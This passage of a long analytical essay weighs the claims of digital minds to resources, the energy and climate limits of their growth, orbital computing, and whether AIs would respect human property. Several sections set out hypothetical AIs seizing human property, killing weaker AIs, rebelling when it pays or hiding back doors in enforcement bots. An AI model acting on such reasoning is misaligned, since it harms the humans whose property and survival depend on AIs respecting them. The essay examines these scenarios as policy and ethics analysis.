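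If well-being consists in getting what one wants, a designer could make a mind that wants very little. A mind whose only wish was for someone to press a red button would be satisfied after one press. Some philosophers would dismiss that wish as too silly to count. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a designer could choose more respectable wishes, such as for friendship and knowledge, and satisfy them in virtual reality using few resources.

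They also doubt that human-sized minds are the most efficient. Much of the human brain processes detailed vision, yet blind people are just as aware as anyone else and matter just as much. If well-being rises more slowly than resource use as minds get larger, the best use of resources is a vast number of tiny minds. If it rises faster, a few giant minds would be better.

### Doubts about the efficiency claim

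*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* (2020), a critique for the consultancy Arb Research, challenges several of these nine routes, including fast copying. The critic says the argument from fast copying confuses numbers with efficiency. A city contains more happiness than a village, but it may be no better at turning bread into happiness, in which case it has no special claim to the next loaf.

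The critic also finds little evidence that digital minds would need few resources. On the earlier estimates, a mind built from scratch would use slightly more energy on an H100-class chip than the average person does, so the 120-fold advantage is hypothetical. The forty-hectare field could power about 1,400 such minds, or grow enough wheat to feed about 1,300 people who ate only bread, at 300 square metres each. The council would have to treat these numbers as nearly equal. The field could power only five or six emulations at level 4 of Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap.

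Comparing pleasures between minds is harder still. The critic suspects that the greatest possible pleasure may be equally intense in every conscious mind, in which case digital minds could not gain a stronger claim by having more intense peak pleasures. A commenter replied that someone could copy a human brain and then alter the copy in small steps, each making its feelings stronger. The commenter also pointed out that one mind's worst pain might be 20 times as intense as its best pleasure, and another's 40 times. No scale could then make the two minds equal in both their best pleasures and their worst pains. The critic conceded that this probably defeats the simple version of the equal-intensity view.

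A digital mind that never tired of a pleasure might repeat it forever. It could then be worse off than a human, according to theories on which a good life requires a balance of different things.

Shulman and Bostrom themselves see a problem with giving minds unusually strong preferences. If the function u describes everything a mind would choose, then so does

a × u + b

for any positive number a and any number b. A mind with ten times the numbers makes exactly the same choices, so its choices alone cannot show that its wishes are ten times as strong. Cheap living avoids these puzzles, because it can give digital minds an advantage even if they enjoy life exactly as much as humans do. Whether it will depends mostly on engineering.

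### Why a utilitarian would give up everything

Suppose there are R units of resources and humans receive h of them. Each unit produces e_h of well-being in human hands and e_d in digital hands. Total well-being is then

W = e_h × h + e_d × (R − h)

If e_d is larger than e_h, every unit moved from humans to digital minds raises W, so W is highest when humans have nothing. With 100 units and the 120-fold advantage, giving everything to humans produces 100 units of well-being, an even split produces 6,050, and giving everything to digital minds produces 12,000.

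The usual utilitarian argument for sharing, that an extra dollar does more good for a poor person than for a rich one, doesn't protect humans here. Even though the energy in the example is all that keeps the human alive, it would support 120 times as much digital life. Digital minds would also always have a good use for more energy, because they could make another mind. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that simple utilitarianism, if everyone obeyed it, would require humans to hand over everything and die out once they were no longer useful.

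Most people reject that conclusion. Under many theories based on duties and rights, giving away your own property is generous but not required, and taking someone else's is wrong. The farmer could therefore keep his field, but he might also want things that nobody owns yet, such as sunlight in space, or that a government hands out, such as disaster relief. When public resources are scarce, nearly everyone thinks that a much larger benefit to one claimant is some reason to favor that claimant.

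An argument from fairness, which doesn't require adding up well-being, could strengthen digital minds' claim to resources. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to make owners delete older minds and run newer versions on the same hardware. A deleted mind might be a psychological adult who had existed for only a week but could have lived for centuries. If it is unfair for some people to die young while others grow old, such minds would have a strong claim to the electricity needed to keep them running.

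The critic in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* mentions an argument that contractualism, which looks for principles nobody could reasonably reject, demands as much giving as utilitarianism. The critic guesses that this would not oblige humans to give everything to super-beneficiaries, who would seldom face death or serious suffering without the gift. Minds awaiting deletion, by contrast, would face death without it.

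Digital minds with ordinary human values could reach a similar view. Few people would want their government to spend a trillion dollars keeping one village comfortable if the money could rescue millions of people elsewhere. If supporting biological humans came to seem like a similar trade-off, kind and conscientious digital minds might let the human population dwindle.

### Agar's case for never creating them

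The philosopher Nicholas Agar draws the opposite conclusion from the same premise. If such minds would have first claim on what humans need, humans can avoid that claim by not creating them. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, makes this argument about "post-persons", beings with a higher moral status than ours, so it concerns super-patients and does not depend on digital minds needing few resources to live.

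Many philosophers doubt that anything could have a higher moral status than a person. Allen Buchanan treats personhood as a threshold. Once a being can reason about what to do and answer for its actions, reasoning better does not raise its status. Agar replies by comparing moral status to placement in Spanish classes. Students in the intermediate class vary in ability, but they all stay there until they are good enough for the advanced class. He admits that nobody can say what would qualify a being for a status above ours, but argues that only a being that already qualified could fully understand the criteria.

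His evidence for a higher class is that rocks have no moral status, sheep have some and people have more, and he thinks the series is unlikely to end with us. He considers this inference stronger than inferring life elsewhere from Earth alone. But three cases are still very few, and people drew up the categories.

Agar then assumes that post-persons would treat humans exactly as morality requires. Most people would accept sacrificing a few nuclear workers to save a town, but not a lethal experiment on a person to find a cure, although many accept such experiments on monkeys. If the reason is that monkeys rank below us morally, humans would lose their protection once something ranked above them. Post-persons might then be entitled to use human bodies for medical research, or the matter and energy in those bodies for computing.

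Humans would also be the last to receive benefits. Nobody thinks builders should make stimulating homes for sheep while people lack housing, and humans would similarly benefit only if there were enough wealth to satisfy everyone at once. Agar calls post-persons "morally needy" and says that nobody has a duty to create them. Robert Sparrow agrees in *The perils of post persons* that there may be good reasons not to create them.

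Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, argues that the comparison with animals is flawed because monkeys are worse off for sharing the world with people who frequently mistreat them, whereas Agar's post-persons never mistreat anyone. The proper comparison is with a world where people treat animals only as morality allows, and animals might be no worse off there than in a world without people.

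Douglas also imagines a god deciding whether to add people to a world of animals. The people would make the animals' lives worse but would often have rich lives, and it isn't clear that the god should leave them out. Douglas adds that humans who became post-persons might benefit from the change. Ingmar Persson objects in *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* (2013) that Agar's argument favours ordinary persons.

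Humans deciding whether to create post-persons, however, would be in the position of the animals in Douglas's example, not the god, and the animals would have good reason to vote against us. Agar's argument is persuasive if people may give their own interests extra weight when they decide who else should exist, but much weaker if they must be impartial.

### The prediction of slaughter

Other opponents of posthumans expect violence. Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002), in *Protecting the Endangered Human*, write about cloned and genetically altered people and don't mention software minds. They want a treaty, and they want to make it an international crime to start a pregnancy to create a human clone or with a genetically altered embryo. In a passage that Bostrom quotes in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005), they predict that a new species would probably see ordinary humans as "inferior,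 even savages, and fit for slavery or slaughter." Humans who expected this might strike first, so mutual fear could start a war even if neither side had the better moral claim.

Bostrom replies that every society risks one group deciding to enslave or kill another, and that laws and police exist to prevent it. They already protect people of very unequal strength and intelligence. The tallest 90 percent of people could in principle gang up on the shortest 10 percent, but they don't. He also expects enhanced people to differ by degrees and overlap with everyone else, so that no clear line would separate two species. Humans would not have to lose status for posthumans to gain it, just as Western societies extended full moral status to women and propertyless men without taking it away from anyone else.

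This reply is more convincing for enhanced humans than for digital minds. Tall people have short relatives and disagree with one another about most things, so height gives them little reason to form an alliance. A million copies of one em would share memories and loyalties, and could think 1,000 times faster than human police. Bostrom separately considers a being, such as a superintelligent machine, that could take over the planet alone or with a few others, and says its creators would have to make sure it had humane inclinations.

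Even if the law prevented slaughter, people would still have to decide who deserved the land. Giving more beings moral status takes nothing from those who already have it, but giving them land leaves less for everyone else.

### Testing the defences of a human share

In *Humanism for personhood*, an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, James Hughes quotes Annas and Andrews as saying that human rights depend on membership in the human species. He calls people who hold this view "human-racists". Shulman and Bostrom ask more gently whether favouring humans over digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy.

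Shulman and Bostrom suggest the principle of substrate non-discrimination as a test. It gives equal moral status to any two beings that work in the same way and have the same experiences, even if one is made of neurons and the other of silicon. A companion principle gives equal status to beings that differ only in how they came to exist. Under these principles, a perfect, conscious emulation of the farmer would have the same moral status as the farmer.

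The Arb Research critic notes that someone who believes only living neurons can be conscious could accept the principle and still deny that any digital mind matters. Equal status also need not mean equal shares. Many countries pay disabled people extra benefits because they need more, and humans could claim a larger income than digital minds on the same ground. That would justify enough to live well, but not a vast estate.

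One defence gives priority to people who already exist. In the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan, morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". This passes the test because it depends on when a being exists, not what it is made of. Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict version gives us no reason to protect future generations from climate change. The critic answers that one can consider it neutral to create happy people without believing that an act is good only if it makes some particular person better off.

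The more serious limitation is that the priority is temporary. It gives humans a reason not to create digital minds that would harm them, but once those minds exist, they are existing people too. A child born in 2100 would have no priority over a digital mind created on the same day.

Another defence appeals to special ties. Parents put their children first, and governments spend more on poor citizens than on poorer foreigners. This defence also passes the test, but it doesn't separate humans from digital minds. A digital assistant who had worked with a family for twenty years would have closer ties to them than a human stranger on another continent. The emulated schoolteacher would still be someone's sister, and a rule that excluded her while including her biological twin would depend only on substrate or origin.

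Humans might instead claim a share because they have the power to bargain for one. This argument doesn't discriminate by substrate either, but Shulman and Bostrom warn that it comes close to "might makes right". It would also favour digital minds over humans once digital minds became stronger.

Moral uncertainty can favor either digital minds or humans, depending on how people handle it. Suppose a unit of resources would produce 120 times as much well-being for digital minds as for humans. Suppose also that someone is 99 percent sure that creating happy digital minds has no value and 1 percent sure that their well-being counts as much as a human's. If she multiplies the possible benefit by its probability, a unit of resources is worth 120 × 0.01 = 1.2 for digital minds and 1 for humans, so she should give everything to digital minds. If she instead divides the resources in proportion to her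 confidence in each view, humans keep 99 percent.

Shulman and Bostrom find it more plausible to set aside at least some resources for existing humans, even if spending everything on super-beneficiaries would probably be better. They argue partly on this basis for leaving humans 0.01 percent of a vastly larger economy. This argument passes the substrate test because it would apply equally to any new beings whose claims were uncertain.

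### Choosing which minds to make

People could also avoid the conflict by choosing what digital minds want. They could design willing servants, who would be content to be owned and would not mind being switched off, rather than minds that want to own themselves, keep their earnings and go on existing. Human owners would keep the servants' income, though any servants that could suffer would still have moral claims. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza object to designing minds of human-like status without the self-respect to value their own interests.

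Some people would want digital minds to be self-determining. Someone who had her brain scanned to outlive her body would not want the copy to be property, and a lonely person might not believe in the affection of a companion that could never refuse. An emulation of an ordinary person would want freedom from the start, and digital servants might come to want it after many rounds of copying and retraining.

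Shulman and Bostrom consider a compromise in which designers make minds that have lives of their own but support a protected share for humans. Many people would object to parents who edited a child's genes to guarantee its loyalty. Shulman and Bostrom argue that designing a mind is different because a programmer has to choose some preferences and has no natural default to follow. A designer might also make the preference for supporting the human share mild enough to cause no inner conflict. Neither point applies well to emulations, which already have their originals' values and might secretly resent anyone who changes them.

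Creating no such minds would be the safest way to protect humans' share of resources, but it could be an enormous moral loss. Shulman and Bostrom say that, on views that value new happy lives, failing to create super-beneficiaries would be an existential catastrophe because it would drastically reduce the value of the future. On views that give more weight to preventing miserable lives, caution looks better. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at conscious machines or knowingly risks creating them, because such machines might suffer.

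A ban would be hard to agree on and harder to enforce. After years of debate about human cloning, the United Nations General Assembly adopted only a non-binding declaration against it in 2005. Inspectors can identify a cloned baby by testing its genes, but they have no accepted test for whether a program is conscious. Agar's advice also works only if people follow it before a digital mind exists. After that, the mind would have needs, and deleting it might be killing someone.

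## Would their total demand outgrow Earth, and could space absorb it?

If people create digital minds, their total energy demand will be the power each one draws multiplied by the number of minds. Writers who expect little conflict over resources mostly focus on the power per mind, while those who expect a shortage mostly focus on the number of minds.

Suppose each mind ran on 100 watts, like a human body. That is a seventh of what an H100 chip draws, so this assumes more efficient hardware. Eight billion such minds, one for every person alive, would use 0.8 terawatts, or 4 percent of the roughly 20 terawatts that people use now. Solar farms covering about 80,000 square kilometres, slightly less than the area of Austria, could supply that power. Most people would not notice the loss of that land if the number of minds grew no further.

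### Eleven doublings

Low running costs give nobody a reason to stop at eight billion. Twelve trillion minds at 100 watts each would use 1,200 terawatts, about 1 percent of the sunlight that Earth absorbs. That is 1,500 times as many minds, but a population that keeps doubling would get there in fewer than eleven doublings. The time it takes is

t = D × log₂(L / pN)

where D is the doubling time, L is the limit on total power, p is the power each mind uses and N is the starting number. The table takes 1,200 terawatts as the limit and starts from eight billion minds.

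| Power per mind | Minds that 1,200 TW could run | Doublings needed | Time at one doubling a month | Time at one doubling every 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 kW (H100 with server, cooling and idle capacity) | 400 billion | 5.6 | 6 months | 85 years |
| 700 W (bare H100) | 1.7 trillion | 7.7 | 8 months | 116 years |
| 100 W (human body) | 12 trillion | 10.6 | 11 months | 158 years |
| 20 W (human brain) | 60 trillion | 12.9 | 13 months | 193 years |
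| 0.003 W (near Landauer's limit) | 400 quadrillion | 25.6 | 26 months | 384 years |

Better hardware delays the limit by only 20 doublings of demand, even though a mind in the last row uses a millionth of the power of a mind in the first. Twenty doublings take 300 years at the industrial economy's growth rate, but less than two years at the rate Hanson expects of an em economy.

In a footnote, the economists Korinek and Stiglitz put human energy use at about 0.1 percent of the energy that Earth receives from the Sun. The share is nearer 0.01 percent, since 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the planet. Humanity therefore has ten times as much room to grow as they thought, but by the same logic the mistake matters less than it seems, because a tenfold increase is just over three doublings.

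Hanson's monthly doubling applies to the economy, which can grow faster than its energy use. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put world energy use at about 6,000 terawatt-hours in 1800 and 180,000 in 2022. It therefore doubled about every 45 years, a third of the pace Hanson gives for the industrial economy. But Hanson says the industrial economy has grown mainly by making better machines, because nobody could double the number of workers every 15 years. An em economy could grow by making more workers, so its energy use would probably follow its output more closely. Even if energy use again grew at only a third of the economy's pace, the eleven doublings would take less than three years.

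The population would also first have to reach eight billion, which adds 33 doublings if it starts from a single mind. At one doubling a month, those would take nearly three years, longer than Hanson expects the em era to last. The early doublings could be faster, though, because owners of existing computers could switch them to running minds without waiting for new factories.

### Land first, then heat

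Digital minds that relied on solar farms would run short of land well before they used 1 percent of Earth's sunlight. Generating that much power, about 1,200 terawatts, at 10 watts per square metre would take 120 million square kilometres, four-fifths of all the land on Earth. Covering every farm and pasture would yield only about 480 terawatts.

Digital minds could begin with deserts. The Sahara covers about nine million square kilometres and could power some 900 billion minds at 100 watts each. A population of eight billion would fill it in seven doublings. The eighth doubling would require a second Sahara, and the ninth would require two more. Wheat farmers might get offers for their land long before then, because it is closer to power lines than the middle of the Sahara is.

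Nuclear reactors would save land, but nearly all the electricity that a chip uses ends up as heat, and Earth has to become warmer to radiate more of it into space. Balbi and Lingam describe the balance with a standard equation:

S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

S is the sunlight arriving from space, about 1,360 watts per square metre, and A is the share that Earth reflects, about 0.3. Q is waste heat per square metre of the planet's surface and T is the surface temperature. σ is a physical constant, and τ allows for the greenhouse effect. Solving for the temperature rise gives

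ΔT/T₀ = (1 + 4Q / ((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1

where T₀ is the temperature without waste heat, about 288 kelvin.

Waste heat is now about 0.04 watts per square metre. The greenhouse gases that people have added trap 2.7, nearly 70 times as much. Twelve trillion minds at 100 watts each would release 2.4 watts per square metre, slightly less than those gases trap now, and the formula gives a warming of 0.7 degrees. Balbi and Lingam consider such results underestimates, because the formula leaves out further climate changes that the warming would trigger.

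So energy use equal to 1 percent of the absorbed sunlight would seriously burden the climate but not be a catastrophe. The next few doublings would be dangerous. Balbi and Lingam collect several thresholds from earlier research, and the table applies their formula to minds that use 100 watts each.

| Warming | Likely effect | Waste heat | Number of minds | Doublings after 12 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
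| 6°C | Possible collapse of biodiversity worldwide | 10,400 TW | 104 trillion | 3.1 |
| 12°C | Large regions too hot for humans | 21,500 TW | 215 trillion | 4.2 |
| 42°C | Oceans begin losing their water to space | 88,000 TW | 880 trillion | 6.2 |

The energy source affects how soon this happens. A reactor turns only about a third of its heat into electricity, so minds running on nuclear power would cross each threshold at about a third of the numbers shown. Fusion has the same problem. Satellites that beamed power to Earth would bring in energy that would otherwise have missed the planet.

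Solar farms on the ground can add less heat than fuel does because most of the light they use would have warmed Earth anyway. They add heat when dark panels absorb light that the ground would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam calculate that this comes to at most 30 percent of the heat from fuel for the same power, assuming perfect panels. If their other assumptions are unchanged, panels that turn a fifth of the light into electricity would add 1.5 watts of heat for every watt they supplied. The added heat would be lower on a wheat field, which already absorbs most of its sunlight, and higher on pale desert sand. Wind and hydroelectric power add little heat directly, but Balbi and Lingam leave open whether they could meet endlessly growing demand.

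Their main result is that a planet like Earth becomes uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if energy use grows by 1 percent a year. They count from the start of industrial growth, which they place around 1800. Cutting waste heat to a tenth would add only about 230 years. If energy use instead doubled every month, it would rise from today's 20 terawatts to the figure in the last row of the table in a year.

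People or digital minds could cool the planet by blocking sunlight with particles in the air or shades in space. Offsetting the heat from twelve trillion minds would require blocking 1 percent of the sunlight that Earth absorbs, which farmers might tolerate. Offsetting the heat in the last row would require blocking more than 70 percent, and very little would grow in the remaining light.

### What experts expect

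How much of this matters in practice depends on whether anyone creates digital minds and how fast they multiply. Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people on these questions in February and March 2025 for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). The group included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The other four claimed no specific expertise.

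The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and counted only those that could fare well or badly to at least roughly the degree a human can. This excludes unconscious minds, which might use as much electricity. The median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that someone would create a digital mind by 2030, 40 percent by 2040, 50 percent by 2050 and 65 percent by 2100.

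Caviola and Saad then asked respondents to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. They asked how long all digital minds together would take to match the "welfare capacity" of various numbers of humans, meaning how much each group could be benefited or harmed. The median answers were one year to match 1,000 humans, two years for a million, five years for a billion and ten years for a trillion.

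If each digital mind had the welfare capacity of one human, their numbers would double about every five weeks in the second year, but only every six months between the fifth year and the tenth. Even at the slower pace, they would grow from one trillion to twelve trillion in less than two years. But welfare capacity is not a headcount, so a few super-beneficiaries could meet the threshold on very little power, although most respondents doubted that such minds would contribute much in the first decade.

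A minority expected much slower growth. Among respondents who did not answer "never", the average time to match a billion humans was 89 years, and to match a trillion it was nearly 500 years.

Energy could slow this growth. One survey respondent assumed 10^15 operations a second per mind and suggested that, counting gains from better software, there might be enough computing power for a trillion minds when the first one appears. On H100-class chips, a trillion minds at that rate would draw 700 terawatts, or 35 times all the energy people use now. To run them on a tenth of today's energy use, engineers would have to cut the power for each mind from 700 watts to 2, a 350-fold reduction. Other respondents predicted energy limits around 2030 or suggested that a trillion minds might require expansion into space.

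Most respondents reported some connection to effective altruism, the LessWrong forum or AI safety, where people tend to take digital minds seriously. Caviola and Saad warn that this non-random sample may have pushed the forecasts up. They also cite a larger survey of 582 AI researchers, in which the median estimated chance of AI with subjective experience was 25 percent by 2034 and 70 percent by 2100, so the forecasts of when digital minds will arrive are not unique to this group. The growth forecasts, which matter most for land and energy, have no similar check.

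### Today's data centres

Data centres give some evidence that more efficient computing does not necessarily reduce total electricity use. Nvidia's H100 chip does roughly four times as much work per watt as the older V100. Yet the International Energy Agency puts data centres' electricity use at 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and 485 in 2025, a rise of 17 percent, and in 2025 it projected about 945 by 2030. Total use has grown because customers have bought far more computing as it became cheaper.

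Data centres' effects on other people are mostly local so far. Texas paused grid approvals for large new users such as data centres in August 2026. In PJM, a grid that serves 13 American states, the independent market monitor attributed about $9 billion of the cost of securing power for 2025–26 to existing and expected data centres, and households pay part of that through their bills. Land and water are under less strain. Solar farms powering all the world's data centres would cover about 5,500 square kilometres, one ten-thousandth of the world's farmland. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that American data centres used about 66 billion litres of water directly in 2023, less than the country's farms take for irrigation in four hours.

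This growth still depends on human customers. A data centre that loses its customers shuts down, and households that pay more for electricity also get to use the services. Digital minds with their own incomes could keep buying power even if no human wanted anything from them. The figures show that cheap computing can increase total power use, but not whether such minds would multiply until power became scarce.

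### What space could supply

Space has vastly more energy than Earth. Demand would have to double 38 times to grow from 1,200 terawatts to the Sun's entire output. That would take about 570 years if demand doubled every 15 years, but just over three years if it doubled every month.

Other stars could not sustain this growth for long. The nearest is more than four light-years away, so a population that doubled every month would double about 50 times before the first ship arrived, even if the ship travelled at almost the speed of light. If settlers moved outwards at a steady speed, the number of stars they could reach would grow roughly with the cube of time, and steady doubling eventually overtakes any such growth. Space could therefore support an enormous population, but that population would eventually have to stop doubling.

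Building on the necessary scale would also take a long time. To generate 1,200 terawatts near Earth, panels that converted a fifth of the sunlight would have to cover about 4.4 million square kilometres. If each square metre weighed one kilogram, they would weigh 4.4 billion tonnes. Rockets now carry a few thousand tonnes into orbit a year. Digital minds would need to mine the Moon or the asteroids and make most of their equipment there, preferably in factories that could also build more factories, which nobody has yet managed to make even on Earth.

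Rapid growth could make distant projects less attractive. Hanson points out that if the economy doubles every month, a year-long trip to Mars has a "ridiculous" opportunity cost. Money invested at home would grow about 4,100-fold in those twelve months, so the trip would have to return at least as much. He therefore expects less space travel during the em era. Faster growth in demand would increase the need for resources from space but make people less willing to wait for them.

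### Computing in orbit

Low orbit is minutes away by rocket, and companies plan to start there. On 25 November 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission authorised SpaceX to launch Starmind, a constellation of up to a million data-centre satellites. Each would span 70 to 75 metres and generate up to 250 kilowatts, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*.

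The million satellites would together generate about 250 gigawatts at peak, four to five times the average power used by the world's data centres in 2025. That could run 2.5 billion minds at 100 watts each, or about 360 million at the 700 watts an H100 chip alone uses. But it is only about 1/4,800 of 1,200 terawatts.

The project is still mostly a plan. Mathur reports in *Data centres in space* that the licence requires 100,000 satellites by November 2035 and half the constellation by November 2038, while SpaceX's existing network has just over 11,000. The deadline for the full million is November 2040, according to Voice&Data's *SpaceX gets US clearance for 1 mn orbital data centre satellites* (2026). If SpaceX only just met the 2038 target, it would have to launch nearly 700 satellites a day for the next two years. Amazon's satellite business, a competitor, suggested that launching them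 all could take centuries. The commission's chairman rejected that criticism.

The start-up Starcloud ran an advanced processor on a satellite in late 2025, and Google did the same in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US clears SpaceX to launch up to one million orbital data centre*. Elon Musk has promised a first Starmind launch in late 2027. In the right orbit, a satellite is always in sunlight and can collect eight times as much solar energy as the same equipment on the ground.

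But chips in orbit must survive radiation, extreme temperatures and collisions with debris. They also have no air or water to carry their heat away. New Atlas reports 110 square metres of double-sided radiators for each satellite. To get rid of 250 kilowatts, these would have to run at about 100°C by a rough calculation, which is hotter than is good for most chips. Voice&Data cautions that nobody has yet demonstrated the energy or economic benefits at this scale.

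If these problems can be solved, minds in orbit would keep most of their waste heat away from Earth, as long as they did their thinking there and sent down only data. Balbi and Lingam see moving energy use off the planet as one way a growing civilisation could avoid overheating its planet. Otherwise it would have to stop growing, or it would die out.

The option of computing in orbit could also limit what digital minds would pay for land, because nobody would bid more for a field than they would save by using it. A hectare of solar farm produces about 100 kilowatts. If computing in orbit costs $5,000 more per kilowatt than on the ground, a company could pay up to $500,000 for the hectare before orbit became the better deal. Wheat land might sell for only $10,000 a hectare.

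Moving computing to orbit would protect the wheat field from solar farms, at the field's present price, only if the extra cost of orbit fell to about $100 per kilowatt. H100 chips cost more than $40,000 per kilowatt, so computing in orbit would have to cost almost exactly the same as computing on Earth. Building solar farms in empty desert could protect the field sooner, but only until the desert was full.

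### Which would come first

Some pressure on Earth would almost certainly come before large-scale expansion into space, because power grids already face it. Planning disputes might hasten the expansion. New Atlas describes SpaceX's strategy as a way around the land permits, power shortages and local opposition that delay data centres on the ground.

Whether space could relieve the pressure before it became dangerous depends on how fast demand and orbital capacity grow. At the 2025 growth rate, data centres' electricity use would double about every four and a half years and reach 1,200 terawatts around 2089. The licence's targets for 2035 and 2040 imply that orbital capacity would double every 18 months. If SpaceX and its rivals met those targets and kept up the pace, orbital capacity would reach that level around 2058, three decades before it was needed. This would take 4.8 billion satellites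 of 250 kilowatts each, so most would have to go into higher orbits to avoid collisions.

If demand instead doubled every month, it would grow from the power today's data centres use to 1,200 terawatts in about 14 months. No present plan for space could keep up. Unless digital minds built off-world factories in that time, they would have to buy up farmland and heat the planet until the factories were ready. Very capable minds might build faster than any human company, but they would still have to wait for rockets to arrive and metal to cool.

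Some of the evidence that would settle the question should appear before any shortage. Engineers could measure how much power the first digital minds use, and whether their total power use keeps rising as each one becomes cheaper to run. By November 2035, we will know whether SpaceX has 100,000 data centres in orbit. The most informative test would be a factory on the Moon that could build most of a second factory, because the time it took would show how fast industry in space could double. If doubling took a year, industry in space could keep pace with demand that doubled every two years, but not every month. If law or custom kept the number of digital minds near eight billion, and each used 100 watts, Earth could support them without factories on the Moon.

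## Would the property of people who are no longer needed be respected?

A farmer who leases his forty hectares to a solar company for $2,000 a hectare collects $80,000 a year without working. He can live on that only while the company pays, the bank credits his account and a court would help him if either stopped. If digital minds ran the company, the bank and the court and had no use for him, they could keep his rent.

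Ems who remembered him fondly might pay anyway. Some writers would give minds that don't care about him a self-interested reason to pay, by letting digital minds own property too. Those minds would then have something to lose if property stopped being safe.

### The fear of being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi, chief of staff at the automation company Mechanize, argues that digital minds would defend human property to protect their own. He expects human labour to become worthless eventually, but thinks people could still live safely on what they own.

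Guive Assadi's argument starts from how property rights encourage people to work and invest now. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, he gives the example of a restaurant owner who cleans the floors because she keeps the profits, and who might not bother if she thought someone would take the restaurant tomorrow. If seizures become common, people stop working and investing, and even those whose property is safe find less to buy.

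Digital minds that worked for wages would face the same problem as humans. Assadi imagines three types, A, B and C, each more capable than the last. Suppose type A takes over people's jobs and saves part of what it earns. Later, type B does those jobs better, and type A has to live on its savings, as the people it replaced already do. If B and C seized human property because humans no longer contributed anything, they could seize A's savings for the same reason, and C could later do the same to B. A and B would therefore want to prevent the seizure of human property.

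Type C might feel safe, but it could still lose by taking part. Frightened minds of the other two types might strike or demand higher pay, and they would avoid investing in anything that C could take.

This would hold even for AIs without goodwill. An AI that wanted only paperclips could work, invest its wages and spend the returns on paperclips. It would rebel only if it expected to get more paperclips that way, after accounting for the risk of losing. Fear of setting a precedent would also give the indifferent minds in Yudkowsky's sunlight argument a reason to hold back.

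The argument requires minds that plan ahead, and Assadi would give property only to AIs whose goals stay consistent across situations. Ems would qualify easily, and those who retired would depend on their savings as humans would. A mind built from scratch might never want to retire. Assadi suggested on AXRP that such a mind could want to, but his interviewer, Daniel Filan, replied that a company building a worker would prefer one that didn't.

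Assadi expects the first AIs to be easy to make loyal. But he thinks values would drift as later AIs replaced them, and he wants property rights to protect people after that happens.

### One mind, or many that act as one

A single AI far ahead of everyone else would have no reason to respect property, because it would not depend on anyone's work or trust. Assadi accepts this but thinks gradual progress is more likely. AI software can improve itself explosively only if each doubling of total research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency. At the start of 2026, he thought there was about an even chance that this had recently been true. He gave an explosion only a 5 to 10 percent chance, because he thought the supply of chips and outside data could not keep up.

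Many AIs that coordinated perfectly would be as dangerous as a single AI. Assadi doubts that they could coordinate this well. A neural network is opaque even to itself, so one AI could not prove what it would do by showing another its code. Rival AIs might jointly build a "treaty bot" to enforce a deal, but one of them could hide a back door in it.

Filan thinks that AIs might trust one another in ways that humans can't, by checking the records of each other's training or simulating a possible partner to see whether it would cheat. Assadi answers that large differences in sophistication already exist within one economy. A man selling ice cream on a beach does not understand how Amazon organises itself, and Amazon does not take his cart. But the ice-cream seller is protected by police and courts that Amazon does not control. Humans might have no such protection in an economy run by digital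 minds.

### Cutting out those who produce nothing

Filan's main objection on AXRP is that property rights are valuable because they get useful work done, and humans would not be doing any. Digital minds could protect only the property of those who produce something. Digital minds that worked would then be safe, and the economy would lose nothing when humans lost their land.

Assadi replies that type A will also stop being useful while it still owns savings. A rule that only workers may own property is bad for anyone who expects a better worker to replace them.

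Some AIs might never expect to become obsolete. Progress could end once engineers had found the best possible designs, or upgrades could keep older minds competitive. But Assadi suggests that fashions and ways of running companies would keep changing even after basic science was complete, so a mind that was ideal for one decade's economy might be wrong for the next. He adds that if AIs can upgrade themselves forever, perhaps humans can too. Filan thinks upgrading humans would be harder, because designers can make an AI easy to modify and nobody designed the brain that way. Ems would have the same difficulty, since their software copies the brain's structure.

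Filan then supposes that AIs that can never become obsolete do 60 percent of the work and weaker AIs do the rest. Assadi thinks that robbing humans might make the weaker AIs go on strike. Filan answers that the stronger AIs could kill the weaker ones as well and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Human conquerors cannot fill a conquered country with copies of themselves. Assadi replies that the weaker AIs could wreck their computers first, and that small, cheap minds might always be the best choice for repetitive work.

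The objection is strongest if digital minds can find a dividing line that they all expect to last. Unlike a rule against owners who have stopped working, a rule against owners with biological brains does not threaten type A. Assadi points out that most of the world's divisions never lead to war. He thinks "AIs against humans" would become an obvious division if humans kept AIs as slaves, and he gives this as another reason to grant AIs rights.

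Type A would also have reason to distrust any promise from type C that the line would never move. C will be stronger than A, and nothing could stop C from breaking its word once the humans had lost everything. The difficulty of making binding promises could therefore protect humans by keeping digital minds from uniting against them.

The way people treat animals is less encouraging. Filan asks why humans eat pigs if the fear of being next is so powerful, since AIs might one day treat humans the same way. Assadi answers that pigs do not respect anyone's rights in return, and that most people have never thought about AIs that might succeed them, whereas an AI could hardly avoid thinking about its own successors. But Filan notes that most people who work on AI risk are not vegetarians either, even though they think about such successors all the time.

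Filan also worries that if one AI recklessly seized property, the others would have less reason to hold back and might do the same. Even if each AI were very unlikely to seize anything, the risk would add up across many AIs, as it does across generations of ems in Caplan's calculation. Assadi thinks the other AIs might instead stop the offender, to protect the system they all use.

### If people still had something to sell

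In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein also propose giving AIs property, along with rights to make contracts and to sue anyone who harms them. They expect peace to come from trade between humans and AIs, whereas Assadi's argument would work even if the two never traded.

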